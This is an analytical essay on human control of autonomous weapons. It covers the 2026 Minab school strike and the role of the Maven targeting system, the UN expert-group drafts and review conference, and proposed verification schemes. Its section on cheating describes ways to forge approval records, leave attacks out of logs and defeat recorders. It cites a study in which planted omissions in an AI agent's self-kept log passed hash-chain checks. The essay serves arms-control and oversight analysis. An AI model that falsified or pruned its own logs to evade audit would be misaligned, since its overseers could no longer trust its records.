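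On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, missiles destroyed a primary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian harm, has identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children.

President Trump at first blamed Iran for the school strike. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth alleged at a briefing on 10 March that schools in Iran were being used to launch attacks, The Washington Post (2026) reported. By then there was considerable evidence that the missiles were American. On 4 March, NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) used commercial satellite images to suggest that the school was hit during a precision strike on a neighbouring military complex, perhaps because of outdated information. The investigative group Bellingcat then located a video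 of an American Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the complex, and weapons experts identified fragments from the school as Tomahawk parts.

On 11 March, The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) said that a military investigation had preliminarily found that the US carried out the strike. The school building had once been part of the adjoining Revolutionary Guard base, but by 2016 a fence separated the two. According to Just Security, the Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled the building part of the base, and officers at US Central Command reportedly used that data to set target coordinates without checking current images. The school had a website and coloured walls visible from space.

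Later reports described missed chances to correct the error. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) cited public reporting that an analyst had questioned the building's classification as early as 2019, and that officials had kept revalidating it as a target anyway. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that, for the sake of "expediency", officials had bypassed alerts in the Pentagon's targeting platform that warned them to re-verify old intelligence.

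The evidence about AI is less clear. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials described using the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets across the campaign and help choose weapons. Maven is a decision-support system, and none of these accounts describes an autonomous weapon choosing the school. Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake. They said Anthropic's Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

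Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reached the same conclusion from interviews with former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. They said the compound would have been on a list of fixed targets compiled over decades, whereas the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. In this account, people missed changes in satellite pictures that software might have noticed.

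Reports in the autumn described a larger role for AI. A Hindustan Times headline about the strike listed *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* (2026). Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a person had made the final decision, but that was his opinion, not the finding of an investigation.

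These accounts may be compatible. People could have left the wrong label in the database, and Maven could then have recommended the building because of it. Just Security raised this possibility and warned that such a tool might give an old mistake "a false aura of analytical confidence". It is not known whether Maven's recommendation influenced the officers who approved the strike.

Under official procedure, military lawyers examine target lists, reviewers look at targets again shortly before a strike, and a process called vetting checks the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that vetting is optional, although a former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable for a commander to skip it. A lawyer who received the outdated label would have had no obvious reason to object.

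Just Security concludes that the failure to verify the building probably broke the rule of precautions, but that a war crimes conviction under the Rome Statute would be unlikely without proof of intent. It also doubts that command responsibility would apply unless evidence emerged that someone had specifically warned commanders about the misclassification. The reported alerts come close to such evidence, but they warned that data was old, not that the building was a school. EconoTimes reports that a UN mission went further and cited grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

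The Pentagon has been slow to give its own account. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress that the incident "correlated" with an American strike but did not accept responsibility. According to the broadcaster KEYT, lawmakers said a general from outside his command had submitted a first version of the investigation in April and Central Command had kept it. Lawmakers still had not seen it in July. As of early December, the report does not appear to be public.

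Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Software that compares old labels with current maps and pictures might well have caught this mistake. But while the investigation remains secret, outsiders can't judge whether the new checks address what went wrong.

Many of the missing facts may be in the military's own systems. Investigators would need the history of the database entry, the date of the picture on the reviewers' screens, Maven's recommendation, and the name of whoever dismissed each alert. Launch records could also settle a dispute about the number and timing of the missiles. Some witnesses described two explosions and others three, and an injured teacher said that less than a minute separated the first two. If officers had time to learn that the first missile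 had hit a school, they may have had a duty to stop the next one. If they fired all the missiles together, the last real chance to protect the children was the target check before launch.

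## Meaningful human control and the UN talks

While the inquiries into Kunduz, Hawija and Minab began after people had died, diplomats at the UN in Geneva are trying to agree in advance how much human control an attack must have. Campaigners and scholars want that control to be "meaningful". They agree that this requires enough information and time, but disagree about what else it requires.

A hard case shows the differences. Suppose a commander releases the coastal munition over an area of 10 by 20 kilometres. For one hour it may dive on any signal that matches the profile of an enemy air-defence radar, without anyone approving the target. The commander can recall it by radio unless the enemy jams the link. A timer disarms it when the hour is up.

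### Four definitions of control

The British campaign group Article 36, named after the protocol's rule on weapons reviews, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, when it called for such control over "individual attacks". Later that year it set out three requirements. The people who plan and launch an attack must have adequate information about the target area, the aim of the mission, the weapon's effects, and why a specific object has been proposed as a target. A person must start the attack with a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

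Whether the hour-long mission passes depends on when the attack begins. If it begins at launch, the commander has taken a positive action and may know the area well. If it begins when the munition selects a radar, nobody has acted at that moment, and nobody knows why the munition selected that radar. The word "individual" favours the later starting point, because otherwise a state could call a week of searching along a whole coastline one attack.

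An outsider could confirm the launch from a log and the commander's information from a sealed copy of the intelligence file, but nobody can confirm in advance that the commander will be accountable if something goes wrong. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) proposes that rules could apply directly to the target profile. A stored profile is easier to inspect than a commander's understanding because an engineer can read it.

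Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, the latter from Article 36, gave a fuller list in a 2016 briefing paper for the UN talks.

1. The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
2. The user has accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the context of use.
3. People can exercise judgement and act in time, and have the potential to intervene in time.
4. People are accountable to a certain standard.

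Mission length matters most for the information and the timing. A fishing boat moving at 10 knots covers about 18.5 kilometres in an hour, so a boat well outside the area at launch could enter it before the timer runs out. If the area were all open water, a commander would have to check about 2,400 square kilometres, twelve times the search area, to know which boats might enter. With a five-minute limit, the area to check would be about 300 square kilometres.

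The mission could meet these conditions if the munition had done well in trials, the commander had a current picture of the shipping, and the radio link held. If the enemy jammed the link, nobody could intervene and the mission would not meet the conditions. An outsider with access could check the trial results, the timer and the link. But Roff and Moyes set no pass mark, so two honest inspectors could read the same results and disagree about whether the munition was predictable enough.

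In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers of technology at Delft, proposed a more abstract standard, adapted from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. Their tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. Their tracing condition requires the outcome to be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system. That person must be able to understand what the system can do, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does.

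The commander has a strong reason to spare fishing crews. The munition responds to that reason only where a civilian radar sends a recognisably different signal, so it fails the tracking condition whenever the signals look alike. A camera that recognised fishing boats might fix this without adding an operator, while an operator who approved every match in four seconds would add almost nothing. The theory's main attraction is that it does not equate control with an operator's approval, but this also worries people who want a person to take each decision.

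Testers could check part of the tracking condition with pairs of trials that differ only in one morally relevant fact, such as whether the matching radar sits on a military truck or a trawler. If the munition attacks both, it isn't tracking the difference. These trials couldn't settle whether it responds properly to proportionality, because people disagree about the right answer. For the tracing condition, an outsider could check the commander's training record and ask whether the commander had read the trial report. Both would be good evidence of understanding, though not proof.

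Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini argued in 2021 that no single level of control suits every weapon. They used a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it |
| 4 | Software selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto it |
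| 5 | Software selects and attacks with no human involvement |

Amoroso and Tamburrini would require the strictest levels of human control by default. States could allow a lower level for a listed kind of weapon, but only through an international agreement, and only if they were satisfied that people could still prevent indiscriminate attacks, bear legal responsibility, and make the moral decision. A gun that defends a ship against missiles is an obvious candidate for an exception at level 4.

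The hour-long mission is at level 5, or perhaps level 4 if the commander can see each proposed target and has time to veto it over the link. It therefore fails this standard unless states agree on an exception, which they have not done. Of the four standards, this one is the easiest for an outsider to check, because a log can show whether a person approved the strike before the munition dived, though not how carefully they considered it.

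| Standard | Does the hour-long mission pass? | What an outsider with access could check |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Probably not | The launch and the information available to the commander |
| Roff and Moyes | Possibly, while the link works | Trial results, the timer and the link, but against no agreed pass mark |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Only if the munition reacts to signs of civilians | Paired trials and training records |
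| Amoroso and Tamburrini | No, without an agreed exception | Whether a person chose or approved the target |

The table assumes access to the weapon and its records, and none of the four definitions gives outsiders a right to it.

### What the UN drafts asked for

The Group of Governmental Experts has not adopted any of these definitions. Its December 2025 draft states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to keep the use and effects of autonomous weapons lawful, but doesn't define the phrase. Delegates had argued over its meaning that September, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025).

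Instead, the draft GGE on LAWS text lists measures that states "should" take. They should limit the types of target, duration, area and number of attacks, so that the people responsible can anticipate and control the effects. The system must not be able to change its mission significantly by itself, for example by learning during flight. People should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should have a mechanism that destroys or disables it. States should also restrict it to military objects and train its users.

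A state could reasonably say that the hour-long mission meets every item on this list. The mission has a target type, a boundary, a time limit and a timer that disarms the munition, and the munition can attack only once. But the draft doesn't specify whether an hour is too long or 200 square kilometres too large, and it doesn't require anyone to log which limits the commander set.

The December draft also lacked any requirement that a weapon be predictable, reliable, traceable or explainable. Acheson (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* that observers raised this omission in an online consultation with the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, on 28 January 2026. Paragraph 39(c) of the July draft included all four ideas again.

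Of these four, traceability comes closest to technical evidence. During the group's final session, a speaker from Nottingham University proposed defining it as "recording, retaining, and reconstructing inputs, outputs, and behaviors" of the weapon. Under that definition, the munition would have to keep a record of the radio signal, the match and the decision to dive. Without a definition, a state might claim that its weapon was traceable because it kept the design documents.

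The July draft also omitted a restriction on targets. According to the ICRC, earlier versions allowed autonomous weapons to be used only against objects that are military by their nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC wanted that restriction restored.

### The last week of the expert group

The group's mandate required a consensus report, so any of the convention's 128 parties could block it. On the morning of 3 September 2026, with a day and a half left, in den Bosch circulated a revised draft and explained his changes. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-generated transcript of the meeting, records his explanation.

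The largest cut was the former paragraph 34. Under the December version, states were not to manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, except for the few they needed for training and for developing countermeasures. In den Bosch said that some delegations, which he did not name, could not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and that "should" might weaken duties states already had. He therefore removed the whole paragraph and left it for possible future negotiations.

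Austria, Belgium and Brazil said the same morning that they regretted the loss, and Germany, Ireland, New Zealand and others joined them in the afternoon. In terms of evidence, their regret was justified. In peacetime, outsiders could look for breaches of a rule about making or storing a weapon, whereas a rule about how an army uses it applies during a war, when outsiders can see least.

The revised draft also dropped "explainable" from paragraph 39(c). In den Bosch acknowledged that some delegations did not regard the paragraph's terms as agreed concepts in the law of war. He kept "predictable", "reliable" and "traceable", and delegations argued about them at length that afternoon.

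The American delegate preferred to delete 39(c), but was willing to work on the concepts if others wanted to keep them. Israel supported the deletion and objected especially to "traceable", saying it was unclear what standard the terms set or how they related to compliance with the law. Turkey wanted to qualify "predictable", because nobody can guarantee the behaviour of a learning system.

Turkey's objection is sound. Trials can put an upper limit on a weapon's error rate, but that limit can't be zero. Pakistan accepted this and said that nobody was asking for absolute predictability. But according to the UN transcript of the afternoon, it also said it failed to see how states could ensure accountability without "the notion of traceability". Switzerland asked how a commander could estimate collateral damage without being able to predict a weapon's effects. Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Panama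 and Peru also wanted to keep the ideas, and several of them offered to change the wording. Israel was right that the terms were undefined, but the Nottingham proposal showed that definitions were available.

Changes to two other passages received less attention but matter as much for accountability. The first passage, on incidents, had required internal mechanisms for "investigation, reporting and appropriate action" in the December draft. In den Bosch said he had cut the paragraph to its essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". The British delegate noticed that the cut had removed the words about investigating and reporting, leaving the purpose of the mechanisms unstated.

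Some states found even the shortened version too strong. The United States wanted to replace "must" with "need to", because it did not think the paragraph reflected an existing legal duty. Britain and South Korea agreed, Russia preferred "are encouraged to", and Panama wanted to keep "must". The Geneva Conventions oblige states to search for people suspected of the gravest breaches, but they don't expressly require a standing mechanism for incidents with a particular kind of weapon. The American position is therefore defensible as a reading of current law, but weaker as a reason to leave such a duty out of new rules.

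The second passage, on human control, said in the revised draft that states should consider the factors relevant to human judgement "as feasible". Sri Lanka's delegate objected that this wording turned a legal duty into "a discretionary operational preference" and might excuse unmonitored attacks in intense fighting. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots feared that states could read the measures for human control as "an optional menu".

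| Passage | In the draft of 3 September | What delegations said |
|---|---|---|
| Making, storing and transferring unlawful systems | Removed | Some rejected "shall"; Austria, Germany, Brazil and others regretted the cut |
| Explainable | Removed | Chile, Peru, Pakistan and others regretted the cut |
| Predictable, reliable and traceable | Kept | The United States and Israel preferred to delete the paragraph |
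| Investigating and reporting incidents | The words removed | Britain said the sentence now lacked an object |
| Factors in human judgement | "As feasible" added | Sri Lanka asked the chair to take it out |
| Legal review of modified weapons | Kept | Russia wanted it deleted and the United States could not accept it |

The negotiators moved the hardest paragraphs to informal meetings that evening and the next day. By the last formal sitting on 4 September, the paragraph on legal reviews had changed from number 38 to 37, and Turkey referred to the recommendations as paragraph 46, although the previous day's conclusions had run to paragraph 47. If the numbers in the United Nations transcript are correct, the group had dropped or merged at least two more paragraphs overnight. It adopted the report by consensus that night.

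The following week, In den Bosch summarized the result for the review conference's preparatory committee, according to the meeting transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He listed the definition, the lawful-use rules, the requirement of "control and human judgement", measures to reduce risk, and measures on responsibility. He said the measures on risk rested on a requirement that people can understand the weapons' use and expected effects. He did not mention traceability or predictability, so it is unclear from his summary whether the three remaining words of 39(c) survived the final night. "Explainable" had already been removed the day before, and nobody had made restoring it a condition of consensus.

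Austria told the same meeting that the outcome was "quite below our expectations". It complained of "important paragraphs deleted" and of fundamental changes that a few delegations had introduced at the last minute. It still supported the report as a basis for negotiating a treaty.

The adopted definition also adds uncertainty about what counts as part of the weapon. An earlier draft described an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and other technology, but the report refers only to parts "operating together". Sari's EJIL: Talk! post *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that in a network of sensors, software and launchers, the parts that work together may change from one attack to the next. Software that analyses sensor data might count as part of a weapon simply because it can send data to it. The software might then need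 a legal review, which would close part of the gap around decision-support systems. Sari doubts the wording makes clear whether states intended this.

### What states want

The main dispute is over whether new rules should be legally binding. ThePrint reported in March 2026 that Russia and the United States oppose new binding rules and argue that existing law is enough. The two governments defend this position differently.

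Russia told the preparatory committee that it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions or prohibitions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. It agreed that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but wanted each state to decide the "specific forms and methods" of that control. Under that approach, Russia could declare the hour-long mission adequately controlled, and nobody else would have a standard for challenging the claim.

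The United States was broadly content with the structure of the chair's text and concentrated on legal precision. At the September session, it wanted "must" used only where an obligation already exists, and the measures on testing and bias tied more clearly to compliance with the law of war. Its own Directive 3000.09 already requires more testing than the UN drafts do, so its resistance was partly to international obligations rather than to testing itself.

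China supports developing rules within the convention and said it had made concessions to reach the September report. But its idea of what to ban has been very narrow. In a 2018 position paper, it listed five features of the weapons it had in mind: they are lethal, act without human control throughout the task, cannot be stopped once started, strike indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A ban on weapons with all five features would cover almost nothing that an army would want to buy. It wouldn't cover the munition over the coast, which has a recall signal and a timer and doesn't learn.

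European states hold different positions, but most accept a "two-tier" approach, which prohibits autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law and regulates the rest. Austria, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland pressed hardest in September to keep the prohibitions and the detailed measures. France could accept the text as it stood, but pointed out that it was "not a treaty". Britain wanted the text to be legally and operationally sound, and later called for a new mandate with broad support. Norway thought the draft would need corrections and had found only a "razor-thin landing zone".

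The number of states asking for negotiations has grown quickly. In September 2025, 42 states said in a joint statement they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70, including 66 parties to the convention. Halfway through the November conference, the campaign announced 98 supporters of a binding instrument (Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The last figure isn't strictly comparable, because a state can want a treaty without accepting this draft as its basis.

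In its August 2026 working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called the July draft a strong enough basis for negotiating a treaty in 2027, but proposed two further restrictions. One would prohibit the development and use of autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The other would restore the limit to objects that are military by nature.

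The ICRC gives practical reasons for both. A sensor can hardly tell whether a soldier is wounded or trying to surrender, and police or armed groups might acquire a weapon that targets people. Limiting targets to objects such as warships would avoid the problem of civilian vehicles, such as buses, that soldiers use only temporarily. Neither addition would require logs or outside inspection, but an inspector with access could check both additions more easily than "context-appropriate" control, by looking for human shapes or buses among the munition's stored profiles.

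Stop Killer Robots also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and wants the measures on human control to be obligations. In *Box IV* (2026), the campaign asked the group in March 2026 to remove a phrase that presented testing, training and legal reviews as "in addition to" states' legal obligations. It feared that the phrase would leave these measures outside the law. Human Rights Watch concluded in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the adopted report understated the group's progress but was enough to start negotiations.

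The UN General Assembly votes, so it can express a majority view that the Geneva talks cannot. In November 2025, its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution on autonomous weapons by 156 votes to 5. The United States and Russia voted against it, although the United States had supported the first such resolution two years earlier. The 2025 resolution urged the convention's parties to complete the set of elements "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). Such resolutions do not bind states, and the convention's parties still had to agree unanimously on what to do next.

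### The November 2026 review conference

The expert group had recommended that the review conference endorse the set of elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Austria had argued beforehand that another mandate merely to discuss the subject would solve nothing. Russia wanted the group to remain "a forum for discussions".

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended on 21 November, a day late. *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International, reported that it agreed on further talks to develop new rules within two years. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. A diplomat from a country that supports new laws called the outcome "disappointing but could have been much worse".

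The experts will keep drafting until 2028, with sessions resuming in 2027. The conference did not agree to negotiate a new protocol and left the expert group to recommend whether the document should be legally binding, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The same states that disagreed in November will therefore have to agree on that recommendation.

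News reports differ on who was to blame. Reuters wrote that Russia's opposition had weakened the outcome, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributed the lack of a treaty mandate to both the United States and Russia. Under the consensus rule, either country could have blocked the mandate alone.

The new mandate is a modest step forward because the experts now have to develop the rules themselves, rather than only "elements of an instrument". But Turkey had said in September that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. It joined the consensus on the understanding that the report created no new legal obligations, set no new standard of human control and required nobody to share source code. A state that wants to read the document narrowly in 2028 can point to that statement.

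Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate outside the convention, by majority vote. States did this with anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Both treaties were negotiated quickly and contain outright bans, but the United States, Russia and China have joined neither. If they also stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, it would bind few of the largest producers. It might still affect producers outside it indirectly, since allies who had joined could refuse to buy the weapons or to take part in operations that used them.

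### Should the standard stay vague?

The best defence of "context-appropriate" is that the right kind of control varies between weapons, as American officials have argued when defending the similar wording in Directive 3000.09. A rule that a person must approve every engagement could be too strict for a ship's crew facing a volley of missiles, but it would be too weak for an officer who has hours to consider a strike on a house and approves it after 20 seconds.

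A precise rule can also go out of date. If the experts had fixed a maximum search time ten years ago, they would have based it on the sensors and munitions available then. A flexible phrase can stay in place while engineers, commanders and lawyers learn what works.

Vagueness also has a diplomatic use. Delegations that wanted a much stronger text accepted the September draft because they saw it as a starting point. Ireland wanted to keep the disputed concepts in some form "for our successors", and Chile called the document a basis, "not an arrival point". Demanding exact limits on area and time would probably have left the group with no report.

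Critics reply that the phrase allows each state to certify its own compliance. A government can release the munition for an hour, then say that an hour was appropriate in the context because the operation needed it. Since the text sets no limit and requires no record, another government can disagree but can't show that the first one broke the rule. Austria warned the preparatory committee of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" that could undermine international law.

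Vague legal standards are common, and many work well. Drivers must take reasonable care, and attackers must not cause excessive civilian harm. These standards become more specific because someone other than the driver or the commander can apply them, as the judges did in the *Galić* case. The UN drafts combine a vague standard with "internal mechanisms", so the state that chose the level of control would usually also judge whether that level was appropriate.

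The critics are therefore more persuasive when they object to the lack of an outside judge than when they object to flexibility. Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's scheme, rules would vary with the weapon, but states would agree on the exceptions together instead of each choosing its own. For missile defence, for example, operators could have a veto instead of having to give approval. Everyone would know which level of human control applied. However, negotiating the list of exceptions would take a long time, and each producer would ask for one for its own products. That is a serious drawback, since states have struggled for a decade to agree on a definition.

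A smaller change would keep the phrase "context-appropriate" but require commanders to seal a record of the mission's limits before launch, with a short reason why each was appropriate. Other states would still have no say in the limits. But if the munition sank a fishing boat in the fifty-fifth minute, a judge with access to the record could ask why the commander had allowed an hour, and the commander could not invent the reason afterwards.

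## Whether one state could check another's human control

A judge can order a commander from the same country to hand over a sealed record, but a foreign government cannot, and it may one day be at war with that commander's country. If two rival states agreed that a person must approve every attack, each would want proof that the other was keeping the rule, but neither would want to reveal how its weapons work.

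### What inspectors can see

The coastal munition needs a radio link and a ground station only when it is set to require human approval. An inspector who found the ground station would learn that an operator could approve attacks, but not that the munition always waits for approval. Gubrud (2014) makes the same point about drones in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* If a drone has no cockpit and no link to an operator, an inspector can infer that it is meant to act alone, but finding a link doesn't rule that out.

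Reading the software would help only a little, because programmers can obscure it and the owner can load another version when the inspectors leave. Trained models add a further problem. As Küsters and Conradie point out, two systems with identical chips and code can behave very differently depending on their training.

A ban on all armed drones would be much easier to check. Altmann notes that inspectors could look for bomb bays, guns and the fittings that hold weapons under a fuselage. But he counted about 40 countries with armed drones in 2024 and expected none to give them up soon.

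Nuclear inspectors could count physical objects. New START, the US-Russian treaty that took effect in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads under agreed counting rules. Every missile and heavy bomber had its own identification number, the two sides exchanged data twice a year, and each could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the inspectors picked a missile and counted its warheads, which stayed covered to hide their design.

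An earlier treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, and the two looked similar inside their launch canisters. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites this method as an example of a physical measurement that any trained expert can repeat, and argues that AI has no equivalent. No known instrument can detect from the outside whether a munition will wait for an operator.

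The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer comparison because it also covers materials with innocent uses. States have declared 97 chemical weapons production facilities for inspection, and inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). But chlorine can purify water or kill people, and inspectors cannot tell from a factory's stocks how they will be used. For such chemicals, the convention relies partly on investigations after an attack. In 2020, its investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah in 2017. A laboratory can identify the traces that sarin leaves in soil. Investigators might identify the munition from the fishing boat's wreckage, but the wreckage would not show whether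 an operator had approved the attack.

| Rule | What inspectors can observe | What a cheating state could do after they leave |
|---|---|---|
| New START's limits | Missiles, launchers, bombers, and the warheads on a chosen missile | Load more warheads, which takes time and may be visible to satellites |
| The ban on chemical weapons | Stocks, equipment, samples and the destruction of old plants | Build a secret plant or misuse a civilian one |
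| A rule that a person approves each attack | Drones, ground stations and radio links | Change a software setting within minutes |

### Gubrud and Altmann's scheme

In 2013 Gubrud and Altmann proposed that inspectors check, after an attack, whether a person had ordered it, instead of looking for the ability to attack autonomously. A treaty would create an organisation to do this, much like the one that enforces the chemical weapons ban.

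1. Register. The state registers the drone with the treaty organisation. Inspectors check the "glass boxes", recorders with a published design, on both the drone and the operator's console.
2. Record. The console saves what the operator saw and did just before and during the order to attack, along with the identities of the operator and the commander. The state keeps this record.
3. Seal. The console's glass box stores a hash of the record and the time of the order.
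4. Match. The drone's glass box detects the launch and stores its own time and hash. The console then sends its code to the drone, which stores that too.
5. Deposit. Inspectors collect the codes on regular visits. Altmann's 2024 version also allows a secure download.
6. Open. If someone questions the attack, the organisation asks for the original record, recalculates the hash and compares the two codes.

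The two clocks can show whether the order came before the launch. If the console recorded the order at 14:03:07 and the drone recorded the launch at 14:03:09, the order could have caused the launch. If the drone recorded 14:03:05 instead, it fired before the order. This check works only if the clocks agree and the owner can't reset them. The console's code on the drone also shows that the two were in contact around the time of the attack.

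Gubrud and Altmann would let the state reveal only selected details of a record. A single hash can confirm only a complete record, so the state would have to hash the video, the commands and the names separately to reveal one without the others.

Under the scheme's strict standard of human control, the commander must be able to distinguish combatants from civilians without relying on a machine's target recognition. An operator who saw only a map symbol and "94% match" would fail this standard even if they had approved the attack, and the saved picture of the screen would prove it. The treaty would exempt some supervised defences against missiles and shells, but no autonomous attacks on people.

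Because the coastal munition destroys itself, the control station would have to calculate both hashes from data the munition sent before the attack. This removes much of the benefit of having two recorders, since all the surviving evidence would come from equipment the state controls. Altmann acknowledges that the rules for such weapons still need work.

### Four ways to cheat

The scheme reliably exposes a state that edits a record after depositing the code, so a state that was careful about cheating would use another method. Altmann wrote in 2024 that cheating and the defences against it still needed systematic study.

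A state could forge the records. The munition would choose its own target while software at the ground station produced a picture, an approval command and a video of someone's hands on the controls. The hash would match because it was computed from the false record. The time stamp makes forgery harder, since nobody can invent the record a month later, when they know which strikes have caused trouble, but software could make the false record during the attack. Requiring operators to carry physical keys wouldn't help much, because the state could leave the keys in the consoles.

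The pace of the fighting offers the best chance of detecting forgery. Altmann lists reactions that seem too fast for a person, and swarms that split into more groups than the available operators could control. If a state had five operators who each needed at least 20 seconds to consider a target, they could approve at most 900 attacks an hour, so 2,000 approvals in an hour would need explaining. A state willing to attack more slowly could stay below 900. It could also order its operators to approve everything, which would produce genuine records and make forgery unnecessary.

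Leaving attacks out of a log is simpler than forging records of them. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proves that signatures and hash chains can't show a log to be complete if the party under audit supplies all the entries. If that party omits an action, the entries and their codes are the same as if the action had never happened, so the log passes every check. The paper cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and false entries in the log that an AI agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

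For weapons, the outside log would have to come from sources the attacker doesn't control. The victim knows something sank the boat, satellites may have photographed the wreck, and fragments may carry a serial number. If the treaty organisation has no code for that time and place, the state has to explain why. Inspectors could also compare the remaining stock with the register. If a stock of 500 munitions has fallen to 180 and the state has deposited 300 codes, 20 munitions are unaccounted for. Some of those may have crashed, though, and a state could fight with weapons it never registered. Russia and Ukraine now build small drones by the million, so a complete register would be very hard to keep. Outsiders would probably notice if a state left out a strike on a school, but they might never learn of one on a lone truck.

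Random checks wouldn't solve either problem. Gubrud suggests that the treaty organisation might open a random quota of records in addition to those of suspicious attacks. Suppose a state has sealed 10,000 records, and 100 of them show that nobody ordered the attack. If inspectors open 300 at random, the chance that they find at least one of those 100 is about 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%. That would catch a careless state, but a state determined to cheat would not seal an incriminating record.

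A third option is to obey the rule in peacetime and change the software when war begins. Gubrud and Altmann answer that a useful autonomous weapon needs extensive development and testing, which would be hard to hide on a large scale. Their argument is less reassuring now that engineers can do so much of this work on a bench with recorded data. It also doesn't apply to a munition like the coastal one, which its owner has openly tested in both modes.

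The enemy might notice in battle that a state had switched to attacking without human approval. Defenders could infer this if they jammed every radio link and the munitions still found new targets, but they would have to rule out munitions that were following a target someone had picked before the jamming began, or receiving orders through a cable. The treaty organisation might have to wait months for the records, and by then the state could have gained what it wanted.

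Of the ways a state can evade checks, refusing access is the easiest to detect and the hardest to punish. Russia and the United States paused inspections under New START at the start of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia barred American inspectors from returning. The United States declared Russia in breach in January 2023, Russia suspended its participation the next month, and the United States later withheld data in response. Russia's refusal was public, but no one could force it to admit inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members a right to demand "challenge inspections", but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that no state has ever used it.

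A refusal to release a record also wouldn't show whether a human approved the strike. The state might be hiding that nobody did, or it might be withholding video that would reveal the quality of its sensors. Gubrud and Altmann's scheme makes protecting sensors a weaker excuse, because disclosure would wait until the information was less sensitive and the state could show only part of it. A state that still refused would look more suspicious.

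### Recorders inside the chip

Some newer proposals would put the check inside the computer. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes devices attached to AI chips that could take snapshots of a computer's memory at random moments and keep hashes of them. The full logs could stay with the owner unless an incident required opening them. An auditor would then receive the snapshots, the code and the input data, and check that the code led from each snapshot to the next.

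Using this on the munition would make forgery harder, because a false record would have to fit what the chip had computed. But the owner would have to disclose sensitive code and data to the auditor, which Gubrud and Altmann's scheme avoids. The chip also could record that an approval signal arrived but not who sent it, so the state could still have a script send the signal.

The devices were designed mainly for data centres. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that engineers might adapt them for drones, but warns that a state could stop the verification and break its commitment at any moment. It argues that the arrangement could still be stable if both sides wanted it and each could respond in kind when the other stopped. That is a reasonable hope for two armies in peacetime, but in a war the side that stops first may gain an advantage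 before the other can respond.

### Does a limit need verification?

In a paper for the Centre for European Policy, a think tank, Küsters and Conradie argue that Western states can defend strict human control on strategic grounds only if they pair it with commitments that others can verify. Game theorists call a promise that a rival can't check "cheap talk". A state that keeps such a promise accepts slower decisions, while its rival has no reason to slow down in return.

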